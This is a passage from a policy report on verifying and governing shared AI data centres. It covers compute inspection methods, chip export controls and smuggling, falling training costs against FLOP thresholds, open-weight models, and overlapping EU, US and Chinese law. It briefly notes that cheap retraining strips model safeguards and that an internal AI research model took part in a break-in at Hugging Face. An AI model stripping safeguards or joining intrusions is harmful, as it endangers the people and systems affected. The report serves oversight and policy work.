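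A modest sample goes a long way. If the operator has falsified one record in a thousand, the chance that 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,200 ≈ 96%

The number of checks does not depend on how busy the site is. The device would not prevent hidden computing, but it would make the results hard to send out over the network. Somebody could still carry the results out on a disc, so the design also needs guards and cameras. Nobody has built the device yet, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

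Exact re-running does not yet work for training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) offers a partial solution for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The operator saves hashes of intermediate results during training, and the customer can later have certain steps repeated inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot see inside. Ansari points out that the secure hardware on current AI chips does not cover several chips working together, while the largest training runs use thousands.

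Engineers are starting to try these ideas on real equipment. The hardware company Amodo describes two projects in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted sensors to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team will try to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is a better test than most, because the researchers in the chip experiments above devised both the disguise and the detector.

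### Secrets on both sides

Operators have good reason to distrust the inspectors' equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier attacks that recovered the structure and weights of AI models from chips' physical signals, so a probe that can detect hidden training may also help a spy steal a model. Their own detector worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 measurements. This suggests a compromise in which partners agree to install sensors that measure less often, although these might still leak some information.

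In the network device, a passive splitter in the optical cable gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that they receive only hashes. Each side uses its own processors, so neither has to trust a chip supplied by the other.

Ansari thinks that better engineering cannot remove the tension between perfect privacy and perfect verification. The strongest objections, though, are to remote shutdown, which would give a few chip-producing countries power over everyone else's machines. The IAEA cannot remotely switch off a member's reactor, and a shared project could likewise accept sensors and inspectors without allowing remote shutdown.

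Secrecy is hardest to manage between the United States and China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese, American and European researchers and published by the Safe AI Forum, draws on past cooperation and suggests first turning broad goals into specific claims that somebody can check. It presents three approaches as complementary: verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. Inspectors and audits would presumably belong to the oversight approach, re-run computations to the proof approach, and sensors or secure chips to the infrastructure approach.

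As next steps, they call for research and development that both countries can trust, for testing, and for talks with public authorities and companies about what would be acceptable. They do not claim the tools are ready. Amodo points to a nuclear precedent for joint testing, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An AI version could begin with a rack of ordinary chips and a published model, so neither side would have to expose anything valuable.

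### Why a jointly run site is easier to check

CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board includes jointly operated data centres among the ways to verify AI without compromising the systems. The experiments suggest why joint operation would help. Kimpson's detector fails if the operator cheats during the reference recording, and in a rival's national data centre, inspectors would have to take the operator's word for what was running. At a joint site, the partners' own engineers could set up the machines and watch them run. They could also choose the software and make sure it logged the batch sizes needed for exact re-running.

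Partners also have little need to search for hidden sites. To find out whether one of them has used more than its share, they only need to check a building whose address they already have. But a partner's compliance at the joint site doesn't show what it does at home. If the United States and China ran a data centre together, each could follow every rule there and still train a forbidden model elsewhere.

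Verification is harder when a data centre has many customers. Kimpson's method needs a recording of every kind of declared work, and a gigafactory with hundreds of customers would have new kinds every week. The method is better suited to a reserved block of chips, such as one that is supposed to run a single published model. Identity checks and chip-hour totals are more practical for small customers.

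Some uses would be hard to detect even at a well-run joint site. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, so it could easily fit within the 5.9% that power readings may miss. A customer can split a large job among several providers, none of which sees the whole job. Re-running a request confirms which model answered it, but inspectors would still have to judge whether the customer had a harmful purpose.

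### What a regional project could adopt now

The least technical methods are the most widely supported. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for verifying international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and five protect whistleblowers, but only three include re-running declared work. Staff are a good source of evidence because a large secret training run needs engineers, some of whom may talk. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous.

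An EU gigafactory or a similar project elsewhere could put the following into its contracts before it opens:

- Inspectors may enter at short notice, compare serial numbers with the register and interview staff in private.
- The operator reports each large customer's chip-hours and gives inspectors the power readings for each hall.
- Chip suppliers enable location checks on every chip they deliver.
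- The operator logs software versions and batch sizes, and keeps a sample of its work long enough for inspectors to re-run it.
- Builders leave room for power probes and splitters on the outgoing cables, which will be cheaper than adding them to a working site.
- One rack is available for independent teams to test new methods and publish the results.

Foreign cloud companies that run their share of a gigafactory independently would need the same duties in their contracts, because the operator may have no logs of their work. Otherwise inspectors could check the public share carefully but know little about the rest.

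## Will control over chips remain control over AI?

Inspection and export controls both depend on a handful of companies making a limited number of expensive chips, so a few governments can attach conditions to nearly every sale. Buying thousands of chips also leaves invoices, and the data centre that houses them is hard to hide. Inspectors could check every registered data centre and still lose track of AI development if developers stopped needing large sites or found a supplier that set no conditions.

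A Chinese company that sold good chips to anyone would undermine export controls, but inspectors could count its chips as easily as Nvidia's. More efficient training methods would undermine both export controls and inspections, because developers would need fewer chips, and a small number is easier to buy quietly and to hide.

Ownership of chips was still becoming more concentrated at the last count. The five largest American owners held a 71% share, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

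### China's shortage of chips

China is the best test of chip controls, because the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of Horinger, one of the country's largest AI sites. They estimated the buildings' power capacity from the cooling units on and around them, then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside. They estimated that the site held about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They thought only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

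The gap will probably last for some years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site in early 2028, far fewer than Colossus 2 has now. China has plenty of electricity, and Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to American export controls. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

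Huawei's main shortage is currently the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese production of this memory is growing, but Nvidia is also learning to do more with each gigabyte. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei hopes to make up for its older manufacturing methods by stacking circuits, but its first AI chip built this way is not due until 2030.

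Even with 7% of the leader's capacity, Horinger would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than four days and 10^26 FLOP in 36 days if Huawei's software could keep the chips at 40% of their top speed. Export controls have kept China behind the United States, but not below the compute thresholds that governments have written into law.

Chinese developers have also adapted to the export restrictions. Gomes recounts that DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and claimed it rivaled leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. In December 2026, TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and starting to train them.

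Running a model is easier to move to Huawei's chips than training one, because it does not need thousands of chips working together. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* cites a count in which 100 of 103 Chinese models from a single year were trained on American hardware. DeepSeek's progress with Huawei still weakens the controls indirectly, because using Huawei chips to run models frees Nvidia capacity for training.

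### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies offset part of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips abroad. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, or about twelve Horingers. Its forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027 predates the American rule of November 2026, which restricted the practice. According to unnamed sources cited by *The Business Times*, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

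Others smuggle the chips into China. The available totals measure different things:

- Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, or up to 1.5 million chips. The higher number allows only 1 kilowatt per chip. If the power figure includes cooling and other equipment, the total is closer to 750,000.
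- Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This covers a single route.
- Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

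If Grunewald is right, stopping both practices would cut Chinese computing power nearly in half. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) similarly finds that, with strict enforcement, the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 would be 12 times the total available to Chinese companies, rather than 6 times. Its projections for 2030 depend heavily on how fast China expands its own chip production.

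| American policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese companies may rent through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict: tight limits on renting, smuggling and licensed sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Opponents of tighter controls, including Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argue that such controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner. If they are right, and strict controls cause the fast growth while looser ones would have kept it slow, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. The only benefit of strict controls would then be a larger lead before 2030.

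Those years may matter most if AI systems take over much of the work of building their successors, as Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls expect, because a short lead could then become a lasting one. These supporters also argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too. Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and changes among the president's advisers will probably keep the administration from committing fully to either policy.

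The dispute matters less for a shared data centre in Europe or South-East Asia that just needs a supplier. China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for export, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026). A project that opens in 2028 will therefore almost certainly use American-designed chips, under American conditions.

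### The falling cost of a given ability

Efficiency gains threaten chip controls more than Huawei does. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, was falling about 13-fold a year. Some abilities have become cheaper much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

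Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models. The rate also depends on the test. In earlier work that the paper cites, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

Any of these rates would soon make a limit set in dollars obsolete. Suppose the partners in a shared data centre require extra checks on any customer who spends more than $1 million a year on running AI models. At 13-fold a year, the same results would cost, two years later,

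$1,000,000 ÷ (13 × 13) = $1,000,000 ÷ 169 ≈ $5,900.

A customer who would once have been checked could now get the same results for $5,900 without a check. Another could spend just under the $1 million limit and get results that would have cost $169 million when the partners set it. The partners could lower the limit to $5,900, but they would then have to check many small businesses.

### Why the figure does not carry over to FLOP

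Dividing a FLOP threshold by 169 as well would be a mistake, because prices fall partly as chips get cheaper and competition cuts sellers' profits, and neither changes the number of operations a model needs. After allowing for both, *The Price of Progress* attributes only about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms.

The 13-fold figure is also about running models, while the legal thresholds are based on the FLOP used to train them. A developer can increase training FLOP while reducing the compute needed for each answer, by training a small model for much longer than usual so that it performs like a larger one.

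To update a training threshold, regulators need to know how fast the compute needed to train a given ability is falling, and estimates vary widely. The MIRI researchers rely on an estimate of threefold a year. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests the rate might be 60-fold, although a commenter argues that part of its analysis overestimates the rate. The table shows what an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take in two years. Training times assume 10,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed.

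| Annual fall in training compute | FLOP needed after two years | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 29 days |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.2 days |
| 13-fold (the running-cost figure, wrongly applied) | 5.9 × 10^22 | 4 hours |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 | 12 minutes |

Even if training efficiency improves only threefold a year, a developer could match the models the EU's threshold was written for after two years while staying well under it. A limit on training budgets would become outdated sooner, because chips also get cheaper. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models grows 5-fold a year and the cost 3.5-fold, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. Combined with the threefold efficiency gain, this would make a model of a given ability about 18 times cheaper to train after two years. A $100 million limit would have to fall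 to about $5.4 million to cover the same models.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing 5-fold a year, which would make them 25 times as large in two years. A threshold meant to catch only the leading models should therefore rise 25-fold in that time, while one meant to catch a particular dangerous ability should fall to a ninth of its current level. Starting from the same level, the two would then differ by a factor of 225, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. This would exempt many ordinary models but also let more developers reach today's abilities unsupervised. Partners could instead use a FLOP threshold to decide who must report a training run, and test the finished model to decide which rules apply to it.

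Having more chips remains an advantage even as AI methods become more efficient. If better methods let everyone do three times as much with the same hardware, the owner of Colossus 2 still has 14 times Horinger's computing power and can use the new methods to train a stronger model. Control over chips should therefore provide control over the most advanced models for longer than it provides control over abilities that already exist.

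### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models shorten the delay before a new ability spreads. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

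The most capable open models still need expensive servers, but smaller models soon match them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. If that continues, an ability that first needed a large data centre will reach home computers within about a year, and inspectors and export officials can do little to control it there.

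Hardware rules can still restrict large-scale use. A person can run a model slowly on one graphics card, but a company with millions of customers needs thousands of chips in buildings that inspectors can find. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick report that at least 16 companies headquartered outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon through its cloud service. A government could require such companies to screen their users or stop offering the model. This would help against misuse that needs many copies running at once, such as automated fraud against millions of people, but would do little to stop someone who runs a model on their own machine to get a few dangerous answers.

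### Would restricting open weights make AI safer?

Gomes argues that stopping developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models could make AI less safe. Most countries cannot train an advanced model, so downloading one is their main chance to control one themselves. If governments restrict downloads without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI.

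Gomes also doubts that restriction addresses the right weakness. Cheap retraining removed the safeguards from both an open model and a closed commercial one, which was retrained through its developer's own online service. Gomes therefore prefers open weights with safeguards in the chips. Failing that, governments could combine restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, which should keep more users where auditors can see them.

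A developer keeps some control over a closed model because it can inspect the examples a customer submits for retraining, close the customer's account, and withdraw the model if somebody finds a serious flaw. It can do none of this once the customer has a copy of the weights.

The evidence that restrictions drive use underground is also indirect. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade hardware controls and ignore their employers' rules. But if a developer never publishes a model's weights, people cannot run the model at home unless somebody steals the weights.

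Safeguards built into chips could be up to eight years away. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may stay concentrated for only about that long, so the safeguards could arrive just as suppliers lose the power to insist on them. Until the safeguards arrive, Gomes's preferred policy would in practice mean open weights without them.

Gomes's case is strongest for models no better than those already on the internet, because withholding another one protects nobody. Restricting a model ahead of every published one gives people time to fix vulnerable software and prepare other defences. With a gap of three months, they may not have much longer than that unless the leading open-weight developers, most of them Chinese, also restrict theirs. Partners who follow Urenco's example and keep a jointly trained model's weights secret could publish them once someone else has released an equally capable model.

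## Which country's rules apply to a shared project and its models?

Partners who train a model together must obey several countries' laws, whether or not they publish the weights. In a hypothetical case, an EU country hosts a site with 25,000 H100-equivalents, the minimum for a medium gigafactory when it opens. A neighbouring country outside the EU pays for part of it. The chips are American, and the European subsidiary of an American cloud company runs them. A joint company registered in the host country trains one large model over 90 days and offers it to people in both countries.

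If the chips average 40% of their top speed, the site does

25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^19 FLOP a second.

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the training run uses about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Four grounds for legal authority

The host state has authority because the chips are on its territory. The United States can give orders to the cloud company because its parent company is American, and it also claims authority over the chips because they depend on American technology. The EU and the neighbour can each regulate what companies offer to their residents.

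International law allows these claims to overlap. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, sank a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted one of the steamer's officers. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled the next year that Turkey had the right to prosecute him. It held that states have wide freedom to make laws about events abroad, but may not use their power on another state's territory without permission. An American court can therefore order an American company to retrieve data from a shared site abroad, but the FBI cannot seize the disks there without the host country's permission.

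Authority based on the origin of technology is the most disputed of the four. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this violated international law, and President Reagan lifted the measures within months. The dispute did not settle the legal question, and today's chip licences rest on a similar claim of authority.

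### What the EU AI Act requires

Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends mainly on where a company offers its model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act currently covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign ones if people use their systems' output in the EU. Because the location of the chips is not one of the criteria, most of the Act would not apply to a model the partners trained only for the neighbour's population, even if every chip was in the EU.

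In this case the joint company offers the model in the host state, so it counts as the "provider" and has the main duties. They depend on how long the training run lasts:

| Running time | Total compute | Legal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 hours | 10^23 FLOP | The European Commission's guideline for a general-purpose model |
| 11.6 days | 10^25 FLOP | The EU's presumption of systemic risk |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP | None; the planned run ends |
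| 116 days | 10^26 FLOP | California's and New York's laws on frontier models |

The lowest threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself, and the amendments of July 2026 left it unchanged, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows. The Commission must change that threshold when necessary. If it rose to 10^26, the law would no longer presume that this model posed systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate the model individually.

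According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company's basic duties are to document the model, explain it to businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the duties on systemic risks and serious incidents also apply, and the company must test the model and protect it and its physical infrastructure. If the partners registered the company in the neighbouring country instead, it would have the same duties and also need a representative in the EU.

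The company also has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The partners know this as soon as they approve a 90-day run, so the two weeks start then, not on day 12. A lawyer might argue that Article 2 postpones the notice because it exempts development work on models that are not yet on the market, but the Commission expects companies to tell it about such models during development.

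Only the Commission can enforce these rules on models. The host state could cut off the site's electricity, but it could not fine the company for a poor risk assessment. Stan notes that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a joint company with a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to €15 million.

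Products built on the model may have a different supervisor. Since July 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been solely responsible for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It would therefore supervise the joint company's own chatbot, while a national authority would normally supervise a diagnostic tool that a hospital built on the same model.

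The Act may still apply if the partners keep the model for their own ministries. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exemption for purely internal use that excludes models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. The question of internal use became more pressing in July 2026, when an internal OpenAI research model played the largest confirmed part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

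The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Partners who want to bar both countries' armed forces from using the model therefore have to write that into their contract.

### American orders for data

American law reaches the project through the export licences for its chips and through the cloud company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a cloud company under American jurisdiction must comply with a valid order for data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is abroad. The Act grew out of a case in which Microsoft refused, in 2013, to hand over a customer's emails that it stored in Dublin. An American appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court.

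An American prosecutor who suspects one of the model's users of fraud could get a warrant for the user's requests and the model's answers, even though both are on machines in the EU. Registering the operator as a European subsidiary may not prevent this if the American parent can obtain the data. American law on stored data also covers files that a cloud service creates by processing what a customer uploaded. On a plain reading, that could include the model's weights.

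Under the CLOUD Act, American prosecutors still need a legal basis for each order for data from the site, and they generally need a warrant for the content of communications. The Act does not require a company to decrypt data for which it has no key, so the partners could protect stored copies of the weights by keeping the keys themselves. A running model is harder to protect because the chips need the weights unencrypted, at least inside a secure enclave.

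European governments take the risk seriously. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. He added that this had never happened. EuroHPC scores gigafactory bids partly on how well they protect against foreign law, and an American operator would find that protection hard to offer.

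### California and New York

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, but two states have. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The joint company's model is below that threshold after 90 days of training, but California also counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Another 26 days of such training on the whole site would take the model over the threshold.

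The company would then have to publish a report when it released the model. It would also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. A developer's revenue includes that of any company that controls it, so the joint company would have to publish these plans too if the American cloud company took control of it.

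New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition of the models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Offering the larger model to customers in New York would bring it under the act, but offering it only in the host state and the neighbour would not.

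These state laws may not last. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though, so a company planning to enter the American market should prepare both for these laws to remain in force and for them to be overturned.

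### Chinese law

China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. If the joint company offered its model there, it would probably have to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Chinese regulators can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

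Aryan Sharma argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) that China mostly controls content in advance and gives officials wide discretion over what the rules mean. As a result, companies may face fewer lawsuits but a greater risk of selective enforcement. A European lawyer could tell the joint company fairly precisely when its model will cross the EU's threshold, but predicting which answers a Chinese official will object to would be harder.

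None of this affects a model offered only in the two partner countries. Chinese law could still matter if the neighbour rented machines from a Chinese cloud company. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and lawyers disagree about how far this binds their subsidiaries abroad. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. If the partners kept a backup in China, Chinese authorities could refuse to let it be handed over in response to an American or European order.

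### Where the duties clash

Many of these laws create extra work without contradicting each other. A company can report the same accident to the EU and to California on two different forms. Sharma points out that large companies can afford a compliance team for each jurisdiction, while medium-sized ones have to stay out of some markets or accept legal risk. A joint company with one model and two government owners would probably have the same problem as medium-sized companies.

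Rules about the service are easier to reconcile than rules about training. The company can label answers or block a topic in one country and not the other. It cannot vary the training data in this way, because both countries use the same weights. The EU requires providers to respect copyright owners' refusal to let others mine their work, and applies this to models on its market wherever they were trained. If the neighbour's law lets anyone train on any published book, its national library could lawfully contribute a collection that puts the joint company in breach of EU law. A shared model's training data therefore has to comply with the stricter country's rules.

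Countries' rules conflict most sharply over orders to hand over data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court order is not enough to justify sending personal data abroad unless an international agreement supports it, though other grounds may exist. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, has similar protections for non-personal data held by cloud companies. An American court may hold a cloud company in contempt for refusing an American warrant, but complying may expose the company to a GDPR fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

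The CLOUD Act lets a company ask a court to cancel an order that would make it break foreign law, but only if the foreign country has a special agreement with the United States, as the United Kingdom and Australia do. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 and still had none in 2025. Without an agreement, the company has to rely on general principles that let American courts weigh the other country's interests.

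The EU now makes similar demands. Since August 2026, prosecutors in one member state have been able to order a service provider that does business in the EU to produce electronic evidence, wherever it stores the data. A prosecutor in the host state could therefore demand records from a server in the neighbouring country, whose secrecy laws might forbid the company to hand them over. The company can object under the EU's rules, but a European court decides.

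### When the weights cross the border

Suppose the joint company sends a copy of the weights to a state data centre in the neighbouring country, where the health ministry uses the model to answer patients' questions. The United States no longer requires a licence to export weights, and the rule it repealed would not have covered this model, which was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

The AI Act does not cover the ministry's service as long as people use its answers only in the neighbouring country. The joint company keeps its duties under the Act because it offers the same model in the EU. Its duty to protect the model from theft plausibly extends to the ministry's copy, since a thief could get the same weights from either country. The Commission can ask the company how it protects the copy but cannot inspect the ministry's building. If the model gave dangerous advice and the neighbouring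 country made the incident a state secret, the company might never learn about a fault that also endangered its European users.

The neighbour may also retrain its copy. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. In this case the threshold is

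7.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is 30 days on the whole site, or about two years on 1,000 H100s in the neighbouring country. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the neighbour could make the model much more dangerous without becoming its provider under the guidelines.

The copy may later return to the EU inside a product. If a company in the neighbouring country builds a tutoring app on it and sells the app in the EU, that company is responsible for the app, while the joint company is normally responsible for the model. An original developer can avoid responsibility for the model by explicitly excluding the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The joint company could do this for a version made only for the neighbouring country, but it would keep its duties for the version it sells in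 the EU.

Data protection law can also apply to a model's weights. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so regulators have to assess each case. If people could extract personal data from these weights, sending the weights to the neighbour would count as exporting personal data. A transfer to Switzerland would be fairly simple because the EU recognises Swiss law as adequate, but a transfer to Serbia would need additional safeguards such as standard contract terms. Sharma cites a €290 million Dutch fine against Uber for sending drivers' data to the United States without sufficient protection.

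The CLOUD Act would affect the neighbour's copy of the weights only if a company under American jurisdiction controlled it. American prosecutors could order an American cloud company storing the copy to hand it over, but if a state-owned company stored it, they would normally have to ask the neighbour's government for help.

### Choosing one governing law

The partners could choose a single law, such as the host state's, to govern their contract. The contract would settle who owns the weights, who pays any fine from the Commission, and whether the neighbour may retrain or publish its copy. The partners could also agree to arbitration, since most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958. A contract is the best way to attach duties to the neighbour's copy of the weights, because the neighbour can agree to duties that EU law cannot impose on it.

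A contract cannot remove a regulator's powers, however. The Commission could still fine the joint company, and an American court could still order the cloud company to produce data. The host state could sign a treaty offering the neighbour a digital embassy at the site and promising to keep its own police out, but even a treaty would not let an EU member waive the Commission's powers under EU law.

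### Recognising each other's assessments

Under mutual recognition, the joint company would test its model once and both governments would accept the results. Sharma suggests copying the EU's practice of recognising other countries' data protection laws as adequate. Tshilidzi Marwala makes a similar proposal in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* and argues that this would stop developers from moving to the country with the laxest rules.

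The neighbour would have little to recognise under the AI Act, because the Act does not require an independent certificate for a general-purpose model. The company assesses its own model and the European Commission supervises. Before recognition could work, the two sides would have to agree on a common assessment and on who could carry it out. California's law allows limited recognition, letting a company meet some duties by following an equivalent federal rule chosen by state officials. The officials may choose only federal rules, so a report to the Commission would not count.

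Recognition can also end suddenly. The EU and Switzerland had long accepted each other's assessments of medical devices under an agreement. In May 2021, during a dispute over their wider relationship, the EU did not update that agreement when its new device rules took effect, and Swiss manufacturers could no longer rely on it. The EU's Court of Justice also struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and 2020. A shared project would need to be able to meet each country's requirements separately if recognition ended.

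Even without a treaty, the neighbour could pass a law accepting the documents that the joint company prepares for the Commission. This would save the company most of the extra paperwork, but the EU would have no duty to accept the neighbour's assessments in return.

### Common technical standards

Common standards would give both regulators the same test to apply. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments write international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 into national law. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so it would help the partners show that somebody was responsible for testing the model, but not that the model was safe.

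Standards for the models themselves are much less developed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the EU had published only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models and instead recommends a voluntary code of practice, but following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. The joint company could follow the code in both countries and still have to defend its choices to the Commission.

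Marwala would also require developers to keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored a model. A passport could go with the copy to the neighbour, so that the neighbour's regulator would have the original test results. It would become inaccurate as soon as the ministry retrained the model, unless somebody were required to update it. Standards also cannot settle disagreements about values, such as whether a model may discuss a banned political party.

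### Certifying governments

Another approach is to check whether each government can regulate AI properly. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify governments that adopted and enforced them. Those governments would then supervise companies themselves. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

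This would help most when the weights cross the border. A certified neighbour would need a regulator able to supervise the health ministry's copy and require the ministry to report accidents. The Commission would still have no power over the copy, but it could have some confidence in it.

Nobody has set up such an organisation, and a certificate would not settle which of two well-run legal systems applies. The United States and the EU might both qualify and still issue conflicting orders about the same data. If a country lost its certificate, its careful companies would also be penalised along with its careless ones. In aviation, for example, the United States downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021 because of shortcomings at its aviation regulator. No Mexican airline could add new services to the United States until September 2023, however good its own safety record. Under Trager's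 plan, the joint project could lose its next chips because the neighbour failed to regulate an unrelated developer.

### Duties on the cloud company

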